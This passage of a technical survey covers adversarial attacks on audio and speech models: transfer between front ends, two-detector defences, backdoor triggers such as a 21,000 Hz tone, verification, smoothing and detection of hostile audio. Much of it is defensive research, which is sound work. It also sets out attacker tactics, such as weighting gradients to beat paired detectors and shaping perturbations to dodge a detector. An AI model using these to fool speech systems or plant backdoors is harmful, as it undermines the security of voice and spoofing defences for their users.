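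The tests with different input lengths give a stronger reason for doubt. The waveform detector in the table is a RawNet that reads 64,600 samples, about four seconds. Deng and colleagues cut the altered recordings short and fed them to RawNets that read 48,000 or 40,000 samples. Perturbations made for the first RawNet fooled the other two only 1% of the time, although all three take the waveform. When shorter recordings were extended by repeating their opening, the rate was 0 or 1%. Hardly anything transferred to a RawNet, whatever front end it came from, so the change of front end can't explain the zeros in the table. Between feature detectors, 73% to 100% of attacks still worked after the recordings were cut.

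The lopsided results for the waveform and spectrogram detectors (99% one way, 0% the other) also suggest that the ResNets were easier to fool. Every attack in this study tries to make a fake pass as genuine. A ResNet may detect fakes by faint traces that any added noise would mask. If so, almost any perturbation would fool it, and attacks would transfer almost perfectly even if the detectors had little in common. Adding random noise at the same SNR would have tested this.

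Hiding the feature settings wouldn't have helped the defender much. When Deng and colleagues changed the number of cepstral coefficients or the length of the Fourier transform, attacks made for one feature detector still succeeded against another 74% to 100% of the time.

### Spectrogram attacks turned back into sound

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result with music in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked a network that identifies genres from STFT spectrograms, rebuilt audio from the altered spectrograms, and fed it to a network that takes the waveform. The second network's accuracy across ten genres fell from 78.3% to 27.9%.

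The paper controls for damage from the rebuilding. Koerich and colleagues kept the original phase and rebuilt unaltered recordings in the same way. The waveform network identified 78.3% of those correctly and 78.0% of the originals, and the rebuilt audio matched the originals at more than 90 dB SNR. The rebuilding accounts for essentially none of the drop. (They didn't run the test for mel spectrograms, because audio rebuilt from those was very noisy even without an attack.)

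They did not control for loudness. The single-step attack had an SNR of 14.6 dB, which gives the perturbation almost a fifth of the music's amplitude, and the iterative attack had 20.2 dB. Four listeners heard a difference in every pair of clips, usually describing it as slight background noise. The order of the results points to loudness too:

| Attack | SNR | Accuracy, spectrogram network | Accuracy, waveform network |
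|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 14.6 dB | 16.8% | 27.9% |
| Iterative | 20.2 dB | 9.9% | 33.4% |

The iterative attack was better at fooling the network it was made for, but the louder single-step attack did more damage to the other network. Any kind of noise at 15 dB might have caused much of that damage. Both front ends in this test were also fixed, since the waveform network began with frozen gammatone filters.

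Deng and colleagues report SNRs of 38 to 40 dB for their attacks on single detectors. Their printed formula would give half the standard value, which would put the true SNR near 79 dB. That is hard to reconcile with steps that move each sample by 0.001, so the real figure was probably 39 dB or lower. If it was 39 dB, Koerich and colleagues' perturbations had roughly 9 to 17 times the amplitude, relative to the recording. Subramanian and colleagues' feature attacks were quieter than Deng and colleagues', and only one in 1,968 fooled their waveform network. In these studies, attacks on features fooled waveform networks only when they were loud, though the tasks differ too much to make this more than a guess.

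### Replacing MFCCs with learned layers

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed the front end of a small recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine and kept the rest of the network the same. They trained five copies, computed attacks on each that forced a chosen digit, and tried those attacks on the other four. With MFCCs, 42% of the attacks transferred, compared with 60% when trainable layers replaced the MFCCs. Accuracy was 95% in both cases.

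This measures transfer only between models with the same kind of front end, but it is relevant to the attacker's choice of surrogate. MFCCs made the copies' weaknesses less similar, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about shared directions. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that MFCCs smooth the features and so help the model learn smoother decision boundaries. Another possibility is that the learned version needed louder perturbations, which the attack allowed because it penalised loudness without limiting it.

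Other changes had larger effects:

| Change to the recogniser | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per clip instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per clip instead of one | 4% |

Attacks transfer most easily between models that give one label per clip, such as the deepfake detectors and genre classifiers above. With DeepSpeech, a full-sized speech recogniser, no attacks transferred whatever Abdullah and colleagues changed, so they had to use small models to see any effect.

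*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that perturbations fail to transfer because they fit one model too closely. It cites an attack on Kaldi that transferred to a commercial recogniser after the attack's designers made it withstand random noise.

### Speech recognisers that learn from unlabelled audio

Targeted attacks, which make a recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose, transfer between self-supervised models. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, computed perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, at an SNR of 30 dB, and tried them on twelve other recognisers. They scored each attack by how closely the transcript matched the attacker's sentence, word by word. The attacks scored 50% to 81% on six models pre-trained on similar audiobook recordings, about 20% on two pre-trained on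 other collections, and 6% to 8% on four without self-supervised pre-training.

The self-supervised models all take the waveform through learned convolutional layers, but sharing this front end doesn't seem to be enough for attacks to transfer between them. Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 networks from scratch, with the same architecture but no pre-training. On these networks, attacks made for pre-trained models matched 7% to 11% of the target's characters, compared with 25% to 47% on other pre-trained models. Attacks between two networks trained from scratch matched 19% to 23%, hardly more than two unrelated sentences would. The networks trained from scratch were less accurate, but that doesn't explain the gap, because attacks still matched 43% on a pre-trained model with a similar word error rate, about 11%.

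Olivier and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to transcribe speech from only some of the available clues, so two networks may rely on different ones. Self-supervised training, in which a network predicts hidden parts of the audio itself, requires many more clues, so two networks trained this way have more in common. Making a second network output a whole chosen sentence requires a lot of this overlap. When Olivier and colleagues tried only to add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise correct transcript, attacks transferred between ordinary recognisers 18% of the time. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, but *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result. Steering perturbations towards the low-level features of a speech representation model improved transfer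 to three recognisers.

### From waveform encoders to log-mel encoders and back

In 2026 two groups tested transfer between self-supervised models and Whisper, which takes log-mel features. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues trained a generator to disrupt three seconds of speech at 20 dB SNR. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from 2% to between 5% and 19%, but barely raised Whisper-small's, which averaged 4.4% compared with about 4% on clean speech. A universal perturbation and a version of the attack trained on HuBERT also failed on Whisper.

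Xie and colleagues list the log-mel input as one of several possible reasons the perturbations had little effect on Whisper. Whisper's decoder can also fill in damaged words from context, and its encoder can use the clean speech on either side of the three-second perturbation. Xie and colleagues didn't attack Whisper directly with the same generator, so we can't tell whether these perturbations failed to transfer or whether Whisper resists any three-second disturbance at this loudness.

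Liao and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper-small to the waveform models. Most ordinary waveform attacks again transferred poorly. Their own attack, which alters speech features and turns them back into sound with a vocoder, produced word error rates of 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0. So attacks made on a log-mel model can work against waveform models, at least when the attacker only wants to spoil the transcript. Some of these errors may come from the vocoder, which resynthesises the whole recording.

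Shared weights help the attacker far more, whatever the front end. Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser for their own language. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked the public model at 27 dB SNR or higher and tested the resulting audio on privately fine-tuned copies. The table shows word error rates averaged over Polish, Portuguese and Arabic; inserted words can take the rate above 100%.

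| Fine-tuned model | Input | Unaltered speech | Attack made for the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Log-mel | 15.6% | 93.4% |
| Whisper large v3 turbo | Log-mel | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | Waveform | 18.3% | 100.4% |
| MMS-1B | Waveform | 15.9% | 93.1% |

An attack made for one model may fail against another that has the same architecture but different weights. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that attacks did not transfer between three published versions of Demucs, a network that removes noise from speech. Attacks also seem to transfer poorly between models that answer questions about sound and video. In *SoundBreak* (2026), attacks on one model's audio encoder succeeded 89% of the time but transferred poorly to models with other encoders.

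### Requiring two front ends to agree

If attacks rarely transfer between front ends, a defender could run two systems side by side and accept an answer only when they agree. Deng and colleagues' results show how this might work for deepfake detection, if a recording passes only when a feature detector and the waveform detector both call it genuine. Deng and colleagues attacked single detectors and also tried a joint attack, which adds up the gradients of the feature and waveform detectors at each step. The table gives the share of fakes that would pass both detectors.

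| Pair of detectors | Attack on the feature detector | Attack on the waveform detector | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC and waveform | 0% | 39% | 61% |
| LFCC and waveform | 0% | 64% | 61% |
| Spectrogram and waveform | 0% | 99% | 61% |

The pair stops an attacker who knows only the feature detector. An attack aimed only at the waveform detector also defeats the spectrogram pair, and does so more often than the joint attack. An attacker with full access could therefore do better than the joint attack's 61%. Adding the detectors' gradients lets the larger ones dominate the sum, and an attacker could instead weight the gradients or alternate between detectors.

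Such an attacker may need very little extra noise to fool a second front end. Low transfer helps, because if a perturbation made for one network barely affects the other, the attacker can add two perturbations together without either weakening the other. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 55.4 dB for the log-mel DenseNet and 41.8 dB for the waveform one, where a lower figure means a louder perturbation. Two unrelated perturbations at those levels would add up to about 41.6 dB, only 0.2 dB louder than the waveform perturbation alone. Making both networks give the same wrong answer would take more than this, except when there are only two possible answers, as in deepfake detection, where two wrong networks always agree. Panariello and colleagues' filters fooled a detector and a speaker-verification system at once.

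For speech recognition, the defender can compare two transcripts. If W₁ and W₂ are the word error rates of the two systems, and D is the number of word edits between their transcripts divided by the number of words spoken, then

$$|W_1 - W_2| \;\le\; D \;\le\; W_1 + W_2$$

In Xie and colleagues' tests on clean speech, wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of about 2% and Whisper about 4%, so their transcripts differed by at most 6% of the words. Under the strongest attack, the rates were 35.6% and 4.9%, so the transcripts differed by at least 30%. These are averages, and normal and suspicious disagreements are much harder to tell apart in a single short command. An alarm based on disagreement also doesn't recover the words, so an attacker who only wants to prevent transcription still succeeds if the system rejects the audio.

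To get a chosen sentence past the check, the attacker needs one perturbation that makes both recognisers output that sentence. Olivier and colleagues did this for two waveform models, matching 88% and 87% of the target words at 30 dB. None of the studies described here tried this on a waveform model and a log-mel model together, and Xie and colleagues leave joint training with Whisper to future work.

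An attacker without access to both systems has a harder problem. Deng and colleagues' joint attack almost never fooled a RawNet with a different input length, even though its surrogates included a RawNet. A defender might therefore vary the length or starting point of the excerpt that the waveform detector reads. An attacker who knows this can optimise over many random excerpts, as Dörr and colleagues did for shifts in time, but the search would take longer and the perturbation would probably be louder. Excerpt length may not be what stopped the attack, however. The three RawNets presumably also had different weights, and if that was the reason, the attacker would have to find a surrogate whose weaknesses resemble the target's.

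The defender makes that search easy by building either system on a public model. Training from scratch avoids the problem but can reduce accuracy. Olivier and colleagues' networks without pre-training had word error rates of 9% to 11%, against 2% to 3% for the pre-trained ones, though they hadn't tuned the training carefully. Nafez and colleagues kept the public model but tried to stop attacks on it from working on the private model. They fine-tuned on attacks made for the public model and on attacks that work on both, which cut the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. When they let the attacker train a surrogate with the same defence on different data, the error rates of three defended models on Polish and Portuguese rose from 17–33% to 37–49%.

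## What can a defender read, measure or prove about a front end?

An MFCC front end has no trained weights, so a defender can check all of it without involving the neural network. The defender can reimplement it from the published formulas, run both versions on the same recordings and investigate any difference. Feeding in a pure tone is a quicker way to check the settings. With ETSI's 23 bands between 64 and 8,000 Hz, a 1,000 Hz tone is strongest in the eighth band, but if somebody has lowered the upper limit to 4,000 Hz, it is strongest in the eleventh. The defender can also log the features so that, after an incident, investigators can see exactly what the back end received.

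A defender can't tell from a front end's settings alone how they affect security. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) reports that classifiers given 13 MFCCs were extremely vulnerable to attack, and 14% less accurate on average than classifiers given 20 or more. The settings alone would suggest less vulnerability, because fewer coefficients give an attacker fewer directions in which to change the features. Across sampling rates, more accurate classifiers tended to be less robust.

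A defender needs the trained weights to examine a learned front end. A SincNet layer with 80 filters is defined by 80 pairs of cutoff frequencies, which fit on a page. A bank of unconstrained filters has tens of thousands of weights that mean little individually, so the defender has to take the Fourier transform of each filter to see which frequencies it passes. An unconstrained filter can have several peaks in its frequency response, but Zhang and colleagues cite a phoneme recogniser whose unconstrained first layer tended to learn band-pass filters.

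### Reading a SincNet layer

The defender first converts the cutoffs to hertz and draws each band on a frequency axis. Suppose a layer has only four filters, covering 100–300, 250–500, 280–450 and 1,200–1,600 Hz. The first three overlap between 280 and 300 Hz, and none covers 500 to 1,200 Hz.

SincNet's filters cut off gradually, over about 200 Hz, so the actual gap runs from about 600 to 1,100 Hz. The Hamming window still lets a little sound through in that gap, typically at about 1/450 of its original amplitude. The defender can find the true response by computing the filter weights from the cutoffs and taking their Fourier transform.

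A defender can add up the response curves of all the filters to get the cumulative frequency response, which is high where filters are close together and low where there are gaps. This sum counts every filter equally, although the next layer may give large weights to some filters and little or no weight to others. To find the frame bounds, the defender adds the squares of the curves instead.

Ravanelli and Bengio plotted this curve for a SincNet speaker-identification model trained on LibriSpeech and found three main peaks. The first lay in the range of vocal pitch, which averages 133 Hz for men and 234 Hz for women. The second, near 500 Hz, matched the average first resonance of English vowels. The third, from 900 to 1,400 Hz, covered some important second resonances, such as that of the vowel "a". A network with free filters also emphasised low frequencies, but had no clear peaks at the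 vowel resonances.

The peaks make sense for telling speakers apart, but some of the pattern may come from the filters' initial mel spacing, which already puts many narrow bands at low frequencies.

### How far filters move in training

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, measured how much of a learned filter bank comes from its starting point. They trained LEAF's 40 Gabor filters on two tasks, detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species. The filters started from mel or Bark spacing, which are both based on human hearing, from equal (linear) spacing, or from a deliberately poor random arrangement.

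They compared each filter's frequency response before and after training using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. For a bell-shaped filter that shifts slightly and keeps its width, the distance roughly equals the shift divided by the width at half height. A distance of 0.13 therefore means a shift of about 13 Hz for a filter 100 Hz wide. The table gives the average over all 40 filters.

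| Starting filters | Speech detection | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The filters moved further on the bird task, but every bank still looked much as it had at the start, except the random one, which drifted towards linear spacing. If mel filters stayed in place because they were the best choice, banks that started elsewhere should have moved towards them. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the training method is probably at fault, because it settles on an arrangement near the starting point. The filters learned from a linear start performed best on both tasks, although earlier studies had considered linear filters a poor choice for each.

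The training task can also affect how far the filters move from where they started. In *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, Yadav and Zeghidour (2022) trained SincNet and LEAF on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. When the networks learned from the labels, both sets of filters stayed close to their starting scale. When the networks instead learned to recognise which segments came from the same recording, LEAF's filters moved much further from the mel scale, but SincNet's randomly initialized filters still ended up close to where they started.

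A plot of the filters would have missed much of what LEAF learned in that experiment. Yadav and Zeghidour tested the trained networks by fitting a simple spoken-command classifier on top of them. With filters initialized on the mel scale, LEAF reached 75.0% accuracy when training could adjust PCEN and 57.4% when PCEN was fixed.

A defender can also read PCEN's settings. Training with labels gave values around 0.2 for s, which controls the running average of loudness. At that value, a burst's contribution to the average halves in about 30 ms, compared with 170 ms at the usual starting value of 0.04. Training without labels spread s over the whole range from 0 to 1. When s is near 1, the layer divides each channel by roughly its current energy, which removes most of the channel's variation if α is also near 1.

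*Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* partly contradicts the finding that filters stay where they started. In its SincNet layers, trained to recognise phones in TIMIT, some filters became much wider, while the narrow ones kept their mel spacing. When the filters started on other hearing-based scales, the narrow ones moved towards mel spacing. However, the analysis left out wide filters wherever narrow ones covered the same frequencies, which excluded many of the filters that had changed most. Training the filters lowered the phone error rate only slightly, from 18.0% to 17.5% with 30 filters.

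A defender can learn fairly little from finding that a filter bank is unchanged after training. The starting filters may have suited the task, or training may have barely adjusted them. Small movements can still matter. On speech detection, allowing the mel filters to move raised the F1 score, which counts both missed speech and false alarms, from 0.826 to 0.858. Unchanged filters also don't reveal what the back end has learned.

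One benefit is that any limits on amplification the defender worked out before training will still be roughly right. Another is that a filter that has moved a long way stands out. To judge whether it is suspicious, the defender would have to train several clean copies of the network and measure how far their filters move.

### Do readable filters make a system safer?

The published SincNet speaker model has a front end as readable as any learned one, yet Li and colleagues made the model misidentify 99.2% of sentences. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodaev and colleagues, 2026) also describes synthetic-speech detectors, including AASIST, which uses sinc filters, as still vulnerable to adversarial changes.

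The cutoffs show which frequencies can enter the network, but an attack also depends on what the later layers do with them. Li and colleagues' perturbation was strongest between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz. A defender could have seen from the cutoffs that sound in this range reached the back end, but not that a faint, carefully shaped sound there could make the network name a different speaker, because that depends on how the back end combines the 80 channels over time.

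A defender can find out which bands the network relies on for ordinary speech by silencing one filter at a time and recording how the network's output changes. Even if silencing any one band has little effect, an attacker may still find small changes across many bands that together have a large effect.

Readable filters are most useful for ruling out frequencies an attacker could use. If no filter reaches above 4,000 Hz, and the weights computed from the cutoffs confirm it, then an attack at 6,000 Hz will have almost no effect on the front end's output. A defender can get the same assurance from the upper limit of a mel filter bank, which training doesn't change.

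### Triggers hidden in training

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that contain a particular sound, the trigger, and labels them with the answer the attacker wants. The trained model works normally unless the input contains the trigger.

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a 21,000 Hz tone, too high for people to hear, as the trigger. They planted it in three keyword recognisers that took MFCCs from audio at 44,100 samples a second. With at least 200 altered training clips, less than 1% of a set of 58,252 files, a 20 ms tone worked almost every time on two convolutional networks. The third, a recurrent network, was harder to attack. Accuracy on ordinary speech hardly changed. The attack also worked on a phone app with the tone playing from a loudspeaker.

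MFCCs don't block an ultrasonic trigger if the mel bands extend far enough. If the 40 bands that Koffas and colleagues used covered everything up to 22,050 Hz, about ten of them lay entirely above 8,000 Hz. The speech had no energy there because its original sampling rate was 16,000 Hz. The tone added energy to a band that was otherwise silent, and the logarithm made the change large. A defender who recorded the band energies would have seen it easily.

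Limiting the frequency range is a more reliable defence. *FlowMur* (2023) points out that low-pass filters, which are common in speech recognition, easily remove ultrasonic triggers. Resampling to 16,000 samples a second also works if the software first filters out everything above 8,000 Hz. Without that filter, a 21,000 Hz tone produces the same samples as a 5,000 Hz tone, so the trigger would move into the speech range instead of disappearing.

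Most other triggers use frequencies that a recogniser needs. *FlowMur* describes earlier attacks that used electric-guitar effects or a particular timbre. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists birdsong, footsteps and the acoustics of a particular room, and notes that triggers based on natural properties of speech withstand input filtering. *GDBack* (2026) uses an all-pass filter, which delays some frequencies more than others but leaves their strength unchanged. The table shows how a proper conversion to 16,000 samples a second should affect each kind of trigger, judging by its frequencies.

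| Trigger | After filtering and resampling |
|---|---|
| 21,000 Hz tone | Gone |
| Birdsong or footsteps | Mostly intact |
| Guitar effect or timbre | Mostly intact |
| Acoustics of a room | Intact below 8,000 Hz |
| Delays that vary with frequency | Intact below 8,000 Hz |

Other steps in the front end might weaken some of these. MFCCs discard phase, so delays much shorter than a 25 ms frame would barely change the coefficients. Longer delays would move energy into neighbouring frames. Mean normalisation would cancel part of a room's effect on the balance of frequencies, but not its long echoes. *You Are the Trigger* also reports that voice activity detection, which discards stretches without speech, can stop an attack on Whisper that uses environmental sounds.

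None of the backdoor studies described here found a trigger by examining first-layer filters. None of the defences that *GDBack* lists involves examining these filters either. They include reconstructing a likely trigger for each answer, checking whether predictions stay the same when the input is disturbed, retraining on clean data and removing suspicious neurons.

Filter inspection will probably miss most triggers. An MFCC system has no trained filters to inspect. In a SincNet model, a birdsong trigger can enter through the same bands as speech, and the back end can learn to respond to it without any change to the filters' cutoff frequencies. Inspection might help with an ultrasonic trigger, since a filter that reaches 21,000 Hz has no obvious use in a speech recogniser, but it would show only that a trigger could get in.

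### Proving that small changes cannot alter the answer

Testing can show that particular attacks fail, while formal verification tries to prove that no perturbation up to a given size ε can succeed. The verifier lets each audio sample s vary from s − ε to s + ε, then computes, layer by layer, what values the network could produce from any recording within those ranges. If the correct answer always has the highest score, the recording is certified.

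*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a verifier called Prover that covers both a log-mel front end and the recurrent network behind it. Prover can handle weighted sums exactly. It combines the initial filter, the window and the Fourier transform into one table of weights, and uses another for the mel filter bank. The squaring and the logarithm are harder because they are not weighted sums.

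For each of these, Prover replaces the curve with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If a Fourier value x lies between l and u, then

$$(l+u)\,x - \left(\frac{l+u}{2}\right)^2 \;\le\; x^2 \;\le\; (l+u)\,x - l\,u$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the x² curve, and the lower one touches it in the middle. For x between 2 and 4, the upper line is 6x − 8 and the lower is 6x − 9, so they are only 1 apart. A simpler verifier that tracked only the range of x² would establish only that it lies between 4 and 16. The lines also keep track of how x² depends on x, which matters because all the Fourier values in a frame come from the same samples and so can't all take their worst values at once.

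The logarithm needs a positive input. When the range of x is wide compared with its distance from zero, the lower line dips below zero, so Ryou and colleagues replace it with a flatter one that stays just above. If the range includes zero, they use zero itself as the lower bound. For a band energy E between l and u, the logarithm then satisfies

$$\ln l + \frac{E-l}{u-l}\ln\frac{u}{l} \;\le\; \ln E \;\le\; \frac{2E}{l+u} - 1 + \ln\frac{l+u}{2}$$

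A verifier can bound the logarithm between two straight lines over the range of energies a perturbation could produce. The lower line joins the ends of the curve, and the upper line touches the curve at the middle of the range. These bounds are looser for quiet bands. If a perturbation could raise a band's energy from 0.001 to 0.01, the lines are up to 0.89 apart. If it could add the same 0.009 to an energy of 1, they are about 0.00001 apart. The logarithm therefore makes quiet bands harder to verify as well as easier to attack.

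Ryou and colleagues tested Prover on two small recognisers that used ten mel bands. One recognised spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy, and the other 35 words with 80% accuracy. They tried to certify recordings the models already classified correctly, including 100 spoken digits. They measured each perturbation by its peak level relative to the recording's peak, as Carlini and Wagner did.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) later compared Prover with their own verifier, DeepPrism, in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*. The table gives the percentage of recordings certified. Its second column shows how much each sample could change in a 16-bit recording that peaks at the maximum of 32,767.

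| Perturbation | 16-bit units | Digits, Prover | Digits, DeepPrism | Words, Prover | Words, DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 1.0 | 86 | 88 | 14 | 14 |
| −85 dB | 1.8 | 81 | 84 | 6 | 8 |
| −80 dB | 3.3 | 70 | 72 | 3 | 3 |

The certified perturbations are tiny. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech averaged −31 dB, nearly 300 times the amplitude of a perturbation at −80 dB. In their own tests, Ryou and colleagues certified 75% of the words at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. For a recording that peaks at full scale, both levels are below the smallest change a 16-bit file can store. A recording that fails certification isn't necessarily easy to attack, though, because the straight lines allow combinations of values that no real sound produces.

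The share of digits certified depended heavily on how the front end was bounded. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the sloping lines for the square and the logarithm with plain ranges, the share that a basic version of Prover certified fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. DeepPrism's improvements, which concern the recurrent network, raised the certified share from 45% to 83% on one image task, but by no more than three percentage points in the speech results above. Loose bounds on the front end may partly explain the smaller gain on speech, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

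Some verifiers start after the front end, with changes to the features rather than the audio. In *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, Pal and Johnson (2023) varied the two features that a network uses to classify noise as white, pink or brown. They certified 80% of clips when both features could change by 50% of their mean throughout the clip, and 8% when they could change by 90%.

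These changes seem far larger than Prover's, but they are changes to features, and the proof doesn't establish how much the sound itself may change. Some of the paper's other results are also hard to interpret. For a classifier of spoken vowels, Pal and Johnson certified 75% of recordings when all 12 features could change and 68% when only one could. If the size limit was the same in both tests, these results are impossible, because a change to one feature is a special case of a change to all of them.

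None of these verifiers covers a learned front end. The filters would be easy to add, since a trained SincNet filter is another weighted sum. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Prover's digit recogniser received about 150 feature values per recording, while SincNet's first layer produces 236,000 values from 200 ms of sound. For LEAF, a verifier would also need bounds for PCEN, whose running average links each frame to all the earlier ones.

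### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the front end, so it can work with MFCCs, SincNet or anything else. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to the input thousands of times, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. If the winning answer's share of the votes is at least p, that answer can't change for any perturbation smaller than

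$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. R limits the perturbation's total size, ‖δ‖, not the change to each sample. The guarantee is statistical, since the defender estimates p from a limited number of votes, and it applies to the majority vote rather than to a single run of the model.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, tested a log-mel network that recognises spoken commands, using 10,000 noisy copies of each clip. With noise of σ = 0.02, they certified 92.1% of clips, and the median guarantee covered perturbations with an SNR above about 66 dB. In 16-bit speech with an average amplitude of 3,000, a perturbation at that limit averages about 1.5 units. The attacks on Subramanian and colleagues' undefended sound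 classifiers were louder relative to the signal, with SNRs of roughly 42 to 56 dB, so the median guarantee wouldn't cover attacks of that size.

The number of votes limited the result. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.9993, which caps R at 3.2σ. The median radius was at that cap, so at least half of the clips had unanimous votes. Because the cap grows with σ, and accuracy barely fell as σ rose from 0.0025 to 0.02, stronger noise would probably have given larger guarantees.

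The guarantee covers only changes to the features or the waveform, whichever the defender added noise to. On environmental sounds, Park and colleagues certified 68.4% of clips by adding noise to the log-mel features and 65.5% by adding it to the waveform. The waveform figure is the relevant one for a defender worried about altered recordings, because the other covers only changes to the features.

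Smoothing can also be applied to transcripts and to other kinds of change. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) derives a radius within which the smoothed output stays close to a given sentence. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certifies a keyword recogniser against changes in volume, adding noise before the MFCC step. The model classified 93 of 100 unaltered clips correctly, and its certified accuracy was 92% for changes of up to 1 dB and 69% for changes of up to 4 dB.

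A defender can prove that MFCCs with mean normalisation stay the same at any volume, as long as no band reaches the floor and rounding is negligible.

Kushnir and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for spoofing detectors. They apply many randomly chosen changes to a recording, such as filters or shifts in pitch, and calculate an upper limit on the probability that a change of that kind causes a wrong answer. The method treats the detector as a black box, and they apply it to one with a wav2vec 2.0 front end. As with tests on random noise, a good result doesn't rule out a deliberate attack.

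## Can a defender detect or clean hostile audio?

A defender who can't prove that a model is safe can still check each recording before trusting the model's output. Some defences look for signs of an attack and reject the recording if they find any. Others alter the sound to remove the perturbation before the model processes it. Most work outside the model, so a defender can add them to a system with any front end. They usually do well against attackers who don't know about them, but their results are much more mixed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

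### Cepstral features as a separate check

A defender can compute MFCCs from a recording even if the model takes raw audio and doesn't compute them itself. The defender sends one copy of the waveform to the model and another to a program that extracts features. A detector trained to tell attacked recordings from ordinary ones then checks those features. It doesn't need the model's weights or output.

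Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, tested which features work best for detecting adversarial audio. They cut recordings into blocks of about half a second, computed 20 coefficients for each of the 31 frames in a block, and trained a small convolutional network to classify the blocks. One set of attacks came from Carlini and Wagner's gradient method against DeepSpeech, and the other from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm against a keyword recogniser.

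The five kinds of coefficients differed only in their filter banks: mel, gammatone, evenly spaced, reversed mel, and reversed gammatone. A mel bank with 20 filters up to 8,000 Hz has about seven centred below 1,000 Hz and one above 7,000 Hz. Reversing the bank swaps those numbers. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mel (MFCCs) | Reversed mel | Gammatone | Reversed gammatone | Even |
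|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Gradient attack | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Genetic attack | Genetic attack | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient attack | Genetic attack | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Genetic attack | Gradient attack | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

All five could detect the type of attack they were trained on. On an unfamiliar type, MFCCs were little better than guessing. The reversed banks did well when trained on one type and tested on the other, but poorly when the two were swapped. The two sets of attacks also used different speech collections, which may explain part of the drop.

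Speech has little energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation stands out there, but a mel bank averages those frequencies over wide bands. The perturbation also stands out in pauses. For the gradient attack, detectors trained and tested on pauses reached 0.97 with MFCCs and 0.99 with reversed mel, compared with 0.83 and 0.94 on speech alone. *NCCR* (2025) describes another detector, MEH-FEST, that relies on high-frequency energy in pauses, where ordinary recordings have little of it.

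Background noise hides these clues. The reversed gammatone bank did best overall, with an average AUC of 0.81 over six kinds of noise at five levels, compared with 0.72 for MFCCs. In babble, its AUC fell from 0.96 when the noise was 20 dB quieter than the speech to 0.69 when they were equally loud. In kitchen noise, which is strong at high frequencies too, it fell from 0.81 to 0.50 over the same range. These figures are for detectors trained and tested on the same kind and level of noise. Nielsen and Tan didn't check whether the attacks still worked in the noise, so some of the attacks the detector missed may have been harmless.

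The detector also wasn't tested against an attacker who knew about it. Cepstral features have usable gradients, so the attacker could add the detector's score to the loss and look for a perturbation that fools both networks. Keeping the perturbation out of pauses and high frequencies would be an obvious first step.

### Changing the sound and comparing transcripts

*WaveGuard* needs no examples of attacks to train on. It transcribes a recording, alters the sound slightly, transcribes it again, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a set amount. The method is based on the premise that small changes don't much affect how ordinary speech is transcribed, but often stop a finely tuned perturbation from working. Comparing two front ends works similarly, but WaveGuard needs only one recogniser.

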